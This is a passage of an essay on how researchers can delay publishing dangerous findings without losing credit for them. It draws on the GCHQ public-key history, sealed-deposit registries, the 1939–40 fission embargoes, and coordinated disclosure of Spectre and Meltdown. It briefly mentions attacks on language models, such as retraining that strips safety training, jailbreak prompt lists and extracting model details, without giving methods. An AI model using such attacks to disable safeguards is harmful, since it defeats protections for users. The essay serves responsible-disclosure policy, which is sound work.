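The British intelligence agency GCHQ also kept an important discovery secret for decades. Its staff were government employees bound to secrecy, so the embargo was not voluntary, but the case shows how much credit people can recover after a long delay.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he proved it was possible in an internal report in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can encrypt a message by raising it to the power N and keeping the remainder after dividing by N, but reading it requires the two primes.

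Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found nearly the same method in 1977. Their version, called RSA, lets the recipient choose a different power. It became one of the main ways of protecting information on the internet. The public didn't learn of Cocks's version until GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976. By Ellis's account, Williamson wrote up the idea long after he had it, in a report dated 10 August 1976. The written record therefore predates their publication by only about three months, and any longer lead depends on people's memories. A registry can date only what someone deposits, so a holder should deposit a finding soon after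 she has it.

Ellis also used his history to correct a mistake about credit. He had often described Williamson's method inside GCHQ, and colleagues had come to think it was Ellis's own. A deposited file that named the authors would prevent such confusion.

Other cryptographers accepted GCHQ's claim, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie regarded the work as parallel invention. But Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, called it an interesting footnote and predicted that nobody would rename RSA after Cocks. He argued that the British had found the mathematics without seeing its importance, partly because armies could already distribute keys through their chain of command. They also missed digital signatures, which are now among the main uses of public-key cryptography.

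In a *New York Times* article reproduced in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), Diffie recalled Ellis telling him, "You did much more with this than we did." Williamson told the newspaper he had felt bad when others discovered the solution, but accepted this as one of the restrictions of government work. Hellman sympathised, but pointed out that they had agreed to work in secret.

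Ellis writes that cryptographers normally reveal such secrets only after showing clearly that secrecy has no further benefit. Under that rule, whoever wants to open the file has to make the case for it. Academics had published both methods by 1977, but GCHQ stayed silent for another 20 years, perhaps to hide what else its staff knew. An AI registry could avoid such a delay by reviewing a deposit whenever somebody publishes the same finding and requiring the operator to justify keeping the rest closed.

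### Archives with shorter deadlines

Researchers already use several archives that hold work for months rather than decades. The Protein Data Bank usually releases a structure two to six months after deposit. Biologists can ask for release at once, on a chosen date or when their paper appears, but they must release or withdraw the structure within a year of deposit. Until release, the archive keeps the coordinates closed but lists the structure in a brief public entry.

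Hill and Stein used these deposit dates to identify races. The dates are good evidence because a deposit contains the complete structure, along with experimental data that the archive's staff check. Journals also require authors to deposit their structures, so nearly everyone in the field uses the same registry and knows what a deposit means.

The Open Science Framework, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, accepts work from any field. A researcher can make a *registration*, a dated copy of a project that she cannot alter, and keep it private for up to four years. The registration then becomes public automatically unless she has withdrawn it. She can also end the embargo early.

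Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets depositors keep files closed until a date they choose. It normally publishes the title, authors and description immediately, so a team withholding a dangerous method would have to describe it vaguely or restrict the whole record. Zenodo also accepts restricted files with no release date.

| Registry | Who can read a closed deposit | When it opens |
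|---|---|---|
| Academy's sealed notes (2004 rules) | Nobody | At the author's request after two years, or after 100 years |
| Protein Data Bank | The archive's staff | On a chosen date or with the paper, within one year |
| Open Science Framework | The authors and people they invite | On a chosen date, within four years |
| Zenodo | The authors and people they invite | On a chosen date, or never if the author restricts the files |

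A team could use either of the last two today, with some precautions. Both services keep files on their own servers, so their administrators could in principle read them. The team could encrypt the file first, but the service would then release an unreadable file unless the team also published the key.

Automatic opening prevents anyone from keeping a claim sealed indefinitely. But if developers had not fixed the problem by the opening date, the archive would publish a working attack, so a registry for dangerous findings would need someone who could extend the delay. Requiring a new decision every six months would be safer than keeping files closed until somebody asks, because the people who remember a deposit may leave or die.

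### Reporting dangerous capabilities to a coordinator

The nearest proposal for AI is mainly about warning people. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central office, called a coordinator, to collect evidence that AI systems can do dangerous things, such as help someone design a pathogen or attack computer networks. AI companies and outside researchers would report their findings to it. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies and companies able to respond, and give them as much time as possible before the information became public.

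In one hypothetical case, somebody makes a freely available biological design tool much better at designing pathogens. Reporting the improvement would let governments follow the technology's progress and gradually develop countermeasures. A note that stays sealed would protect its author's priority but would not warn anyone.

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to place the coordinator inside the US government and strengthen the duty to report. They also ask AI developers to give independent researchers a clear way to send them findings. They warn that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of being punished for leaving something out, or too little, if they doubted that the law would protect them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required some reporting.

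A coordinator could easily give every finder a dated receipt, and so also serve as a registry. But a duty to report could flood it with minor findings, and a receipt would then mean little to other scientists. The online summary of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also limits the scheme to US companies, law and government. Researchers in Beijing or Paris might not want to give an unpublished attack to an American agency.

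In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. They did not publish the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much a company has to share or what happens if it shares nothing.

This kind of sharing may get a flaw fixed quickly, but it can make credit harder to settle. Once a company's staff have read a rival's finding, they can no longer show that they would have reached it alone. A researcher whose employer shares her result should at least have a dated record of it with her name on it before anyone else sees the result.

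### Guarding a store of dangerous results

A registry full of working attacks would be an obvious target for attackers. Suppose 50 teams each keep one dangerous method, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of having it stolen, so on average one method leaks each year. If all 50 methods were kept only in a registry with the same 2 percent chance of a break-in, the average would still be one a year, but a break-in would leak all 50 at once. Developers who could cope with one new attack might not cope with 50. In practice the teams would keep their own copies too, so the registry would add to the existing risk.

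The operator could reduce this risk by storing only hashes, but then nobody could open a file whose holder had disappeared. As a compromise, the registry could store an encrypted file while other people hold the key.

In 1979 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, published a way to divide such a key. Suppose the key is 7. The holder picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. She gives one trustee the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One trustee alone can't work out the key, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

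If the trustees were a university, a safety institute and a company, none of them could read the file alone, and if one closed down, the other two could still open it. They would need different employers and would preferably be under different governments, because otherwise one court order or one dishonest manager might get two of them to open the file.

The choice of operator also matters because the operator could misuse the findings. A company could use a rival's finding to improve its own models. An intelligence agency might exploit a flaw, as governments sometimes do with software vulnerabilities. A university would have fewer such motives, but probably less money for security. Any operator would need rules against using the registry's contents, and an outside auditor who could see a log of every time someone opened a file.

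### When two deposits match

Two teams may deposit the same finding without knowing about each other. The 2004 rules for sealed notes do not cover this, and the Academy could hardly notice a match between closed envelopes. After opening a note, it can compare the contents with other claims. In January 1847 it opened a note in which the American Charles Jackson described the use of ether as an anaesthetic. Another American, William Morton, also claimed the discovery, and the Academy eventually gave each of them a prize.

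Somebody must read both files to notice a match earlier. Comparing hashes would not work, because two teams would never write exactly the same document. The Protein Data Bank can compare proteins by their sequence of building blocks, but AI findings have no such label. Even Cocks's method and RSA look different at first, and it takes some mathematics to see that Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. A registry could ask depositors for a short standard description that a few experts may read, while keeping the detailed method encrypted.

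Telling both teams about a match could be dangerous, because learning that a real rival has a finished result could frighten a team into publishing at once, even more easily than a rumour could. If the registry tells neither team, both may wait calmly, but it will have let them underestimate the risk.

A notice would be much safer if the teams had agreed in advance to share credit whenever their deposits matched. Neither team could then gain much by hurrying, and they could arrange to publish together. The agreement should require both deposits to contain working results, or people would deposit vague ideas in the hope of sharing the credit.

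Attackers could also use notices to test guesses. Someone who suspected that one word could switch off a model's safeguards might deposit that claim and wait to hear whether it matched anything. Experts should therefore confirm that a deposited method works before the registry reveals a match, and a limit like the Academy's two notes a year would slow the guessing.

The operator could publish the number of matches even if it didn't tell depositors about individual ones. If six of 200 findings matched a new deposit within six months, that would suggest a rate of about 0.5 percent a month, close to the figure for stockpiled software flaws. The true rate of rediscovery would be higher, since some people who found the same thing would not use the registry. Still, the published number would give holders a figure from their own field, which they now lack.

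### Would a hiring committee count a sealed deposit?

The history of the sealed notes suggests that a student looking for a job would impress few hiring committees with a receipt alone. The Academy still receives about 50 notes a year, but an archivist told The Connexion that almost all come from people unaffiliated with a university or research institution. Pour la Science describes long, ambitious theories by depositors who reject established science and hope, always in vain, that opening the note will win them recognition. It also suggests that some earlier depositors expected a note to help them campaign for a post later.

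Anyone can get a receipt from a registry that accepts everything, so a receipt is not evidence of the work's quality. A committee would learn more if the registry asked two specialists to read the file, try the method and write a confidential letter. They could confirm that the applicant had done most of the work and that it was good enough for a leading conference, without describing the method. Committees already rely on confidential references, so they would not have to judge applicants in an entirely new way.

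Such letters would reduce the harm that each month of silence does to a researcher's career. If a letter halved that harm for the student in the earlier worked example, she would wait about 14 months instead of nine. Complete protection against being scooped would extend her wait by much less.

The specialists would be hard to choose. The people best able to judge a new attack on language models are often working on similar attacks, so reading the file might give them ideas. The registry could bar them from publishing on the subject until the file opened, but good researchers might refuse to review on those terms. Specialists might also write generous letters for friends, knowing that the committee could not check the work. Once the file opened, though, anyone could compare it with the letters, if the registry had kept and published them.

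## Delayed release through journals and conferences

Journals and conferences already provide much of what a registry for dangerous findings would need. Their staff record when a paper arrives, reviewers read it in confidence, and hiring committees trust the reviewers' judgment. A researcher with such a finding could therefore submit her paper as usual and ask the editors to delay publication. Physicists proposed this in 1939 because they feared their results would help Germany build an atomic bomb.

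### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, which is called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved there, had been thinking about nuclear energy for more than five years. He saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might be explosive. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews.

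On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard said that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and said nothing about secrecy. Joliot's team now knew that it had a competitor who would probably publish. No cable arrived, and in mid-March the team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

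The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, and a chain reaction depended on that number. He also thought silence would put pressure on Joliot, whose results the Americans could read without sharing their own.

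On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Weart explains that physicists would still send papers to journals to certify who had made each discovery first. Two leading British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, as did Niels Bohr, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

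Joliot answered that the plan was very reasonable but came too late. After another exchange of cables, he said he wanted to publish at once. According to Weart, Joliot and his colleagues later gave several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team thought nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

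The team also feared that rivals who did publish would eclipse them, and could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They thought they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power unless they published discoveries first. The plan to certify priority did little to allay these fears, because a dated but unpublished manuscript would not have impressed a French funder if somebody else had published first.

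An American news service probably made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the French result merely confirmed one from the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The Washington group had seen neutrons that came out some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains Joliot's refusal slightly differently, attributing it to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the plan.

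Joliot's team believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed also overestimated their competition. Even so, one rival was enough to threaten the Joliot team's priority, because the two groups reached the result at almost the same time.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

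### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on his calculation that a nuclear reactor would probably work, but asked the editors not to print it until further notice. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

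Szilard understood that withholding research would hurt a student more than it hurt him. He told a government committee on uranium that physicists who were not yet established should be compensated for giving up publication, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did not take up the idea. In the worked example, such a fund would reduce the career loss from each month of waiting, which a dated receipt leaves almost unchanged.

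That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a suitable moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so they can keep a chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but gave way when a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. Later that year German scientists made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

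In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published a paper on how uranium turns into a new element, neptunium. They had not realised that this was the first step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was already arranging for journals to hold back such papers. Weart dates Breit's proposal for this arrangement to about the beginning of June, while the official history dates it to April.

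Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission that might be dangerous. He mailed each one to a few physicists, who decided whether the journal should print it, and then told the editor their decision. Journals could print the harmless papers, while the rest went only to a small number of people working on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In a 1975 interview for AIP, *Gregory Breit*, he recalled that his group's official subject was isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

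Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American research on fission. It was voluntary, and the government took no part in it. According to the official history, it was very successful, although it was soon rarely needed because most physicists went into war work and stopped submitting papers.

A journal could credit authors for withheld work by printing the date it received their paper, as the *Physical Review* did for the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the journal their first evidence for the element in January 1941. It printed their letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, more than five years later, with a note that it had arrived on 28 January 1941 and that they had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on the elements heavier than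 uranium.

Nobody had agreed when the embargo would end. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from the spring of 1946 in which Tate asked other physicists whether he could print 18 withheld papers. The president of the American Physical Society thought further delay would only interfere with research, but advised him to check with Richard Tolman, who had led the declassification of wartime results. Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that nobody had a legal duty to ask permission, but he thought a prudent editor would take advice in case something in them broke the Espionage Act. Many of the papers came out that April, months after the war had ended and the government had published its own account of plutonium.

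### Why a date of receipt was enough

A date of receipt in the *Physical Review* was better evidence of priority than a hash. The editor had the complete paper, so nobody could doubt what the authors had known. He had no stake in the discovery, and physicists already relied on the dates he printed. The authors also knew that their paper would eventually appear in the journal they would have chosen anyway, so the delay only postponed their recognition.

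Tate could make this offer because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office. Breit needed the agreement of only a few editors to cover the whole country, so a scientist who waited could be fairly sure that his American rivals were waiting too. The war had already stopped laboratories in Britain and Germany from publishing, and the French team had fled to England. The receipt was therefore much more valuable than in 1939, when Joliot could expect to be scooped if he kept quiet. With that danger almost gone, the date was needed only to show which of the waiting scientists had made a discovery first.

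The war also made a lack of publications less damaging to a physicist's career. Most of the physicists soon had jobs in secret projects, where the colleagues most likely to employ them later could see their work. They still competed for credit within these projects. Breit recalled visiting the project's Chicago laboratory, where young men were plainly trying to impress with their presentations because they had their postwar careers in mind.

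An AI researcher today would have the dated receipt but would lack most of these conditions, as well as the shared fear of a particular enemy that changed physicists' minds in 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### Ninety days in computer security

Computer security researchers work in peacetime and compete for credit, but they often delay publishing the flaws they find, under a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Willis (2025), writing for the team, says Project Zero waits a further 30 days for users to install the fix if the company repairs the flaw in time.

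The deadline helps the researcher as well as the public, because she knows when she can publish and the company cannot keep her silent by failing to fix its product. Anthropic uses the same 90-day default for the flaws in its public ledger.

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has also announced, about a week after each report, which company received it, which product it concerns and when the 90 days end. This is meant to warn other companies that build on the faulty product. Its *reporting transparency* page was still listing new reports in November 2026. Such a list gives the discoverer public evidence that she reported something by a certain date, but she would also need a commitment to show what she reported.

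Willis argues that the list will not help attackers, since it gives no technical details and everyone already expects software to have flaws. This is reasonable for an entry that names only a phone's image software, but less reassuring for one that discloses a cheap way to strip the safety training from a leading language model. Rivals and attackers would then know what to look for, and a determined group might find it in less than 90 days.

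### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2017 several groups independently discovered the same serious flaws in computer processors, which they named Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but can leave traces, which attackers could use to read passwords and other secrets.

Jann Horn of Project Zero found both in April and told Intel and two other chip companies on 1 June. According to the Taipei Times (2018), Intel soon told Microsoft, and the large technology companies began preparing fixes in private. In July another researcher, Anders Fogh, wrote a blog post about his failed attempt at a similar attack. Thomas Prescher, an engineer at the German company Cyberus, tried Fogh's idea at home in late November and got it to work. A team at Graz University of Technology in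 Austria succeeded on 3 December.

The secret repairs had helped alert the Graz team. Earlier that year, the team had written a Linux patch for a lesser weakness. In the autumn it noticed programmers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing to get the patch adopted, sometimes without saying why. Amazon had found that a fix could make some operations take about 400 percent longer, yet it still wanted every Linux user to install it. The team concluded that the companies were hurrying to fix something much worse. Because Linux developers work in public, the companies could not protect users without giving rivals a strong hint.

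The Graz team and Cyberus reported the flaw to Intel at about the same time and waited more than a week for an answer. Gruber (2018) quotes a *WIRED* article in which Intel tells the Graz team that it was the fourth to report this kind of attack within a few months. One security expert called that a crazy coincidence. cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) instead explains that researchers start from the same published work, so they see much the same open questions and tend to pursue them in the same ways.

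Intel was at first reluctant to include the latecomers, but after they pressed it, the company put them in touch with the other discoverers, and they shared the credit. The researchers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, names three teams as independent discoverers of Meltdown and two people as independent discoverers of Spectre. The paper *Meltdown* (2018) acknowledges that Horn told Intel in June, and thanks the company for the reward its authors received and for connecting everyone involved. The record therefore shows who came first while still crediting the others, some of whom were about six months behind.

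This was possible because nobody had published before the groups found one another, and because Intel had received every report and could confirm the dates. A latecomer was credited as a co-discoverer by waiting a few more weeks, and might have looked reckless if he had published alone. The case doesn't show how readers later divided their citations, but it is the best evidence that an agreement can remove much of the disadvantage of coming second.

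The companies had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the secret still came out early. On 2 January *The Register*, a technology news site, reported that Intel's products were at risk, after noticing the public repairs. The next day, Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explained that existing reports and growing speculation had increased the danger that somebody would exploit the flaws. Some repairs were not yet ready. None of the discoverers had broken the agreement to claim credit, so protecting their priority further would not have kept the flaws secret for the last six days.

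The agreement had already lasted 216 days from Horn's report to Intel, more than twice the usual period. A flaw in the hardware of most of the world's computers takes longer to repair than an ordinary bug, but with each extra month more people learned the secret and outsiders had more clues. AI companies would face a similar problem if they all began blocking the same unusual kind of request in the same week, because their users would notice.

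### Accepted papers that stay sealed

A security researcher can also get a paper accepted before the public sees it. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic security conferences, lets researchers with accepted papers ask for an embargo until the conference opens. They can choose to withhold the paper, the abstract, the title or the list of authors.

For the 2026 conference, some authors had to make this request by 12 February and others by 9 July. The organisers released all the sealed papers on 12 August. A team in the earlier group could therefore have a paper accepted and keep it sealed for six months, the delay the team in the opening example wants. A student could presumably tell an employer that a leading conference had accepted her paper, although hiding the title would make this harder to check. The acceptance would help her more than an unreviewed sealed deposit.

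The conference's calendar sets the release date, regardless of how dangerous the findings are. A team in the later group had less than five weeks. If developers had not repaired a flaw by 12 August, the team would have had to make some further arrangement or withdraw the paper. USENIX also expects authors to share their code and data when they submit, and to explain in the paper if they do not.

Other security conferences publish papers quickly. Researchers whose papers are accepted for IEEE's 2026 security symposium must submit the final version within a month, and IEEE then publishes it immediately. Others can cite the paper months before it is presented. This protects researchers with harmless results from being scooped while they wait for the conference, but those with dangerous results have to finish coordinated disclosure before they can safely accept a place.

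### Publishing the claim without the recipe

Sometimes a journal can publish most of a finding and leave out the part an attacker needs. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the researchers believed no existing antitoxin worked against this one. Journals normally expect authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but the editors let Barash and Arnon withhold the sequence, which could have helped someone make the toxin, until a treatment was available.

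The authors kept their priority because the discovery itself was public. They could put the paper on a CV and other scientists could cite it, so they avoided most of the disadvantages of staying silent as well as the risk of being scooped. But readers could not fully check the claim without the sequence. Other laboratories, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed, and an open sequence would probably have let others discover this sooner.

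Leaving out a detail works when it is hard to reconstruct from the rest of the paper. For example, a reader cannot work out a gene sequence, with more than a thousand building blocks in order, from a description of what the toxin does. Many AI findings are much easier to reconstruct. If a paper reports that a small amount of ordinary retraining removes a model's safeguards, a competent reader can try it the same day without the authors' code. A team could still withhold a long list of prompts that make a model answer harmful questions, and publish only how often the prompts worked and on which models.

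Carlini's team had little trouble leaving out the size of one OpenAI model, but a rival team published an estimate three days later. Researchers who publish a partial paper should therefore decide in advance what they will do if someone else publishes the missing detail. They have less to lose than researchers who have published nothing, because a rival who supplies that detail would usually get only a small part of the credit.

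### Journals that protect the runner-up

Some biology journals have tried to reduce the disadvantage of publishing second by offering *scoop protection*, a promise not to reject a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before. Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received fewer citations mostly because they ended up in less prominent journals, so editors could remove much of the citation penalty if enough of them made this promise.

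The journal *eLife* told authors that it would not hold a rival's publication against a paper already under review. That helps a scientist who submits promptly, but not one still holding a result back. In *The Importance of Being Second* (2018), the editors of *PLOS Biology* went further and offered to consider a paper for six months after a rival had published the same result. They argued that two groups who reach the same answer independently have replicated each other's work, which makes the second paper useful.

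Six months of protection is long enough for the team in the opening example. If a rival published in the second month of the team's embargo, the team could wait the remaining four months and still have two left in which to submit. In the same situation, a team that planned to wait a year would lose its protection in the eighth month and have to choose between keeping its credit and staying silent for the last four months.

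In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan tested scoop protection with a computer simulation of scientists who compete to answer the same questions. Each simulated scientist habitually collects a certain amount of data before publishing. Collecting more makes the result more reliable but gives a rival more time to publish first. Scientists who earn the most credit pass on their habits to the next generation, much as successful professors train students who work as they do.

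When the first to publish took most of the credit, the population evolved towards smaller samples, and its findings became less reliable. Giving more credit to the runner-up reduced this effect, but scientists still had a reason to hurry. Even with no penalty for coming second, a scientist who finishes each study quickly can complete more of them and may earn more credit overall. Tiokhin and his colleagues therefore do not regard scoop protection as a complete solution. Samples also grew when each new study took more effort to set up, because scientists then had less to gain from running many small ones.

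The simulation supports scoop protection as a remedy for careless work, but its scientists never have a reason to hide a finished result. For a researcher withholding a result, protection would reduce the loss from being scooped, but it would not address the other papers she could be writing or her need for a job next year. It would also apply only if she submitted her paper to a journal that promised it.

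### What AI conferences offer

AI conferences offer a weaker form of scoop protection through their rules on concurrent work. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers not to reject a submission because of a comparison with papers that had appeared online after 1 March, about eleven weeks before the submission deadline. Authors still had to cite and discuss those papers, and reviewers were to check submissions that closely resembled them for copying. Anything that had influenced a submission counted as earlier work, whatever its date.

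Under ICLR's guide for its 2024 conference, authors did not have to compare their work with papers that a journal or conference had published in the previous four months, and reviewers could excuse them for not knowing about papers available only on arXiv. The organisers set new dates for every conference, so researchers who are withholding a paper need to check the current rules before relying on them.

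These rules work better for teams that finish at about the same time than for a team that finishes first and waits. Suppose a team's six-month embargo ends on the day of the NeurIPS deadline. The 2025 rule would protect it against a rival who had posted in the last eleven weeks, but not against one who had posted in the first three and a half months. The team would have to explain what its paper added to that earlier one, even though it had known the answer first. ICLR's allowance for unfamiliar preprints would not help much either, because a team under embargo has usually been watching its rivals closely.

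Conferences could correct this by counting from the date a team can prove it had its result. If the team could show a timestamp or a confidential submission from before the rival's paper, reviewers would treat the two results as simultaneous, even if the team had waited to publish. Organisers would need to limit the wait, perhaps to a year, and check that the dated file contained a working result.

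NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR ask authors to consider harm, but these requirements do not delay a paper's release. NeurIPS has a checklist that asks what safeguards accompany models or data with a high risk of misuse, ICML requires a statement on the work's broader impact, and ICLR has a code of ethics. Keeping a finding secret would be hardest at ICLR, because it posts all submissions online during review. The submissions omit authors' names, but an attacker could use the findings without them. NeurIPS and ICML keep submissions confidential until they have made their decisions.

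A conference that reviews papers confidentially can accommodate coordinated disclosure without a special rule. Carlini's team published its attack on language-model interfaces in March 2024, and ICML gave the paper one of its best-paper awards that summer. Submissions had closed at the start of February, so the team must have submitted the paper before the attack was public. Finlayson's team presented its rival paper at another conference, so neither caution nor coming second kept either team out of a respected venue.

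In 2021 Partnership on AI recommended that conferences and journals ask peer reviewers to consider how well authors had dealt with the possible consequences of their work, and that they create a separate process for reviewing papers that posed particular risks. It also urged the leaders of research organisations to commend people who identify such consequences. A separate process would help a team with a dangerous method, since a small group of experts could judge the paper instead of several randomly assigned reviewers. These experts could also agree to delay publication and later confirm when the paper had arrived, much as Breit's group and the journal editors did.

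But reviewers usually see a paper too late to stop its release. Authors may have posted it on arXiv weeks earlier, which all three conferences allow. A risk review would therefore mostly affect authors who had already chosen to be careful.

### What a sealed paper cannot stop

Preprints are also the main obstacle to any agreement between AI researchers and conferences to hold papers back. In 1940 physicists needed journal editors to publish their discoveries, and Breit could write to all the editors who mattered. AI researchers can reach most of their field through arXiv without a conference's approval, and if arXiv refused a paper, they could post it on their own websites. Even if a conference held back an accepted paper for six months, a rival could post the same method the next day.

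Conferences could reject papers whose authors had broken an embargo. This might deter researchers who had agreed to wait, but rivals who found the method independently would have no agreement to break. To ask those rivals to wait, the organisers would have to discover that they had the method and then tell them that someone else had it too. Intel was able to do this with Spectre and Meltdown because the later discoverers reported the flaws to the company before publishing. A conference usually hears from authors only when they submit a paper, and by then the preprint may already be public.

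AI developers are therefore in a better position than conferences to bring rival researchers together. Someone who finds a flaw in a particular company's model has a reason to tell that company, which can then introduce the discoverers and propose a common publication date. A finding that makes all models cheaper to train has no obvious recipient. Joliot's result had none either, and only his competitors could ask him to wait.

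The team in the opening example could still use a conference to protect some of its credit, and would do best to submit its paper confidentially as soon as it was finished rather than at the end of the embargo. NeurIPS normally takes submissions in May, makes its decisions in September and meets in December, so a team that posts no preprint can stay silent for several months during review. If a rival posted the method in July, the team's submission would already be on record, and reviewers could not fairly expect it to discuss a paper that appeared after it was submitted.

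The team would have to trust the reviewers, who probably work on similar attacks and might recognise how useful this one was. Before submitting, it would also need to ask the organisers whether they could delay publishing an accepted paper if the developers had not finished their repairs by the autumn. If not, the team might have to withdraw the paper and lose the acceptance, just when the student on the team was applying for jobs.
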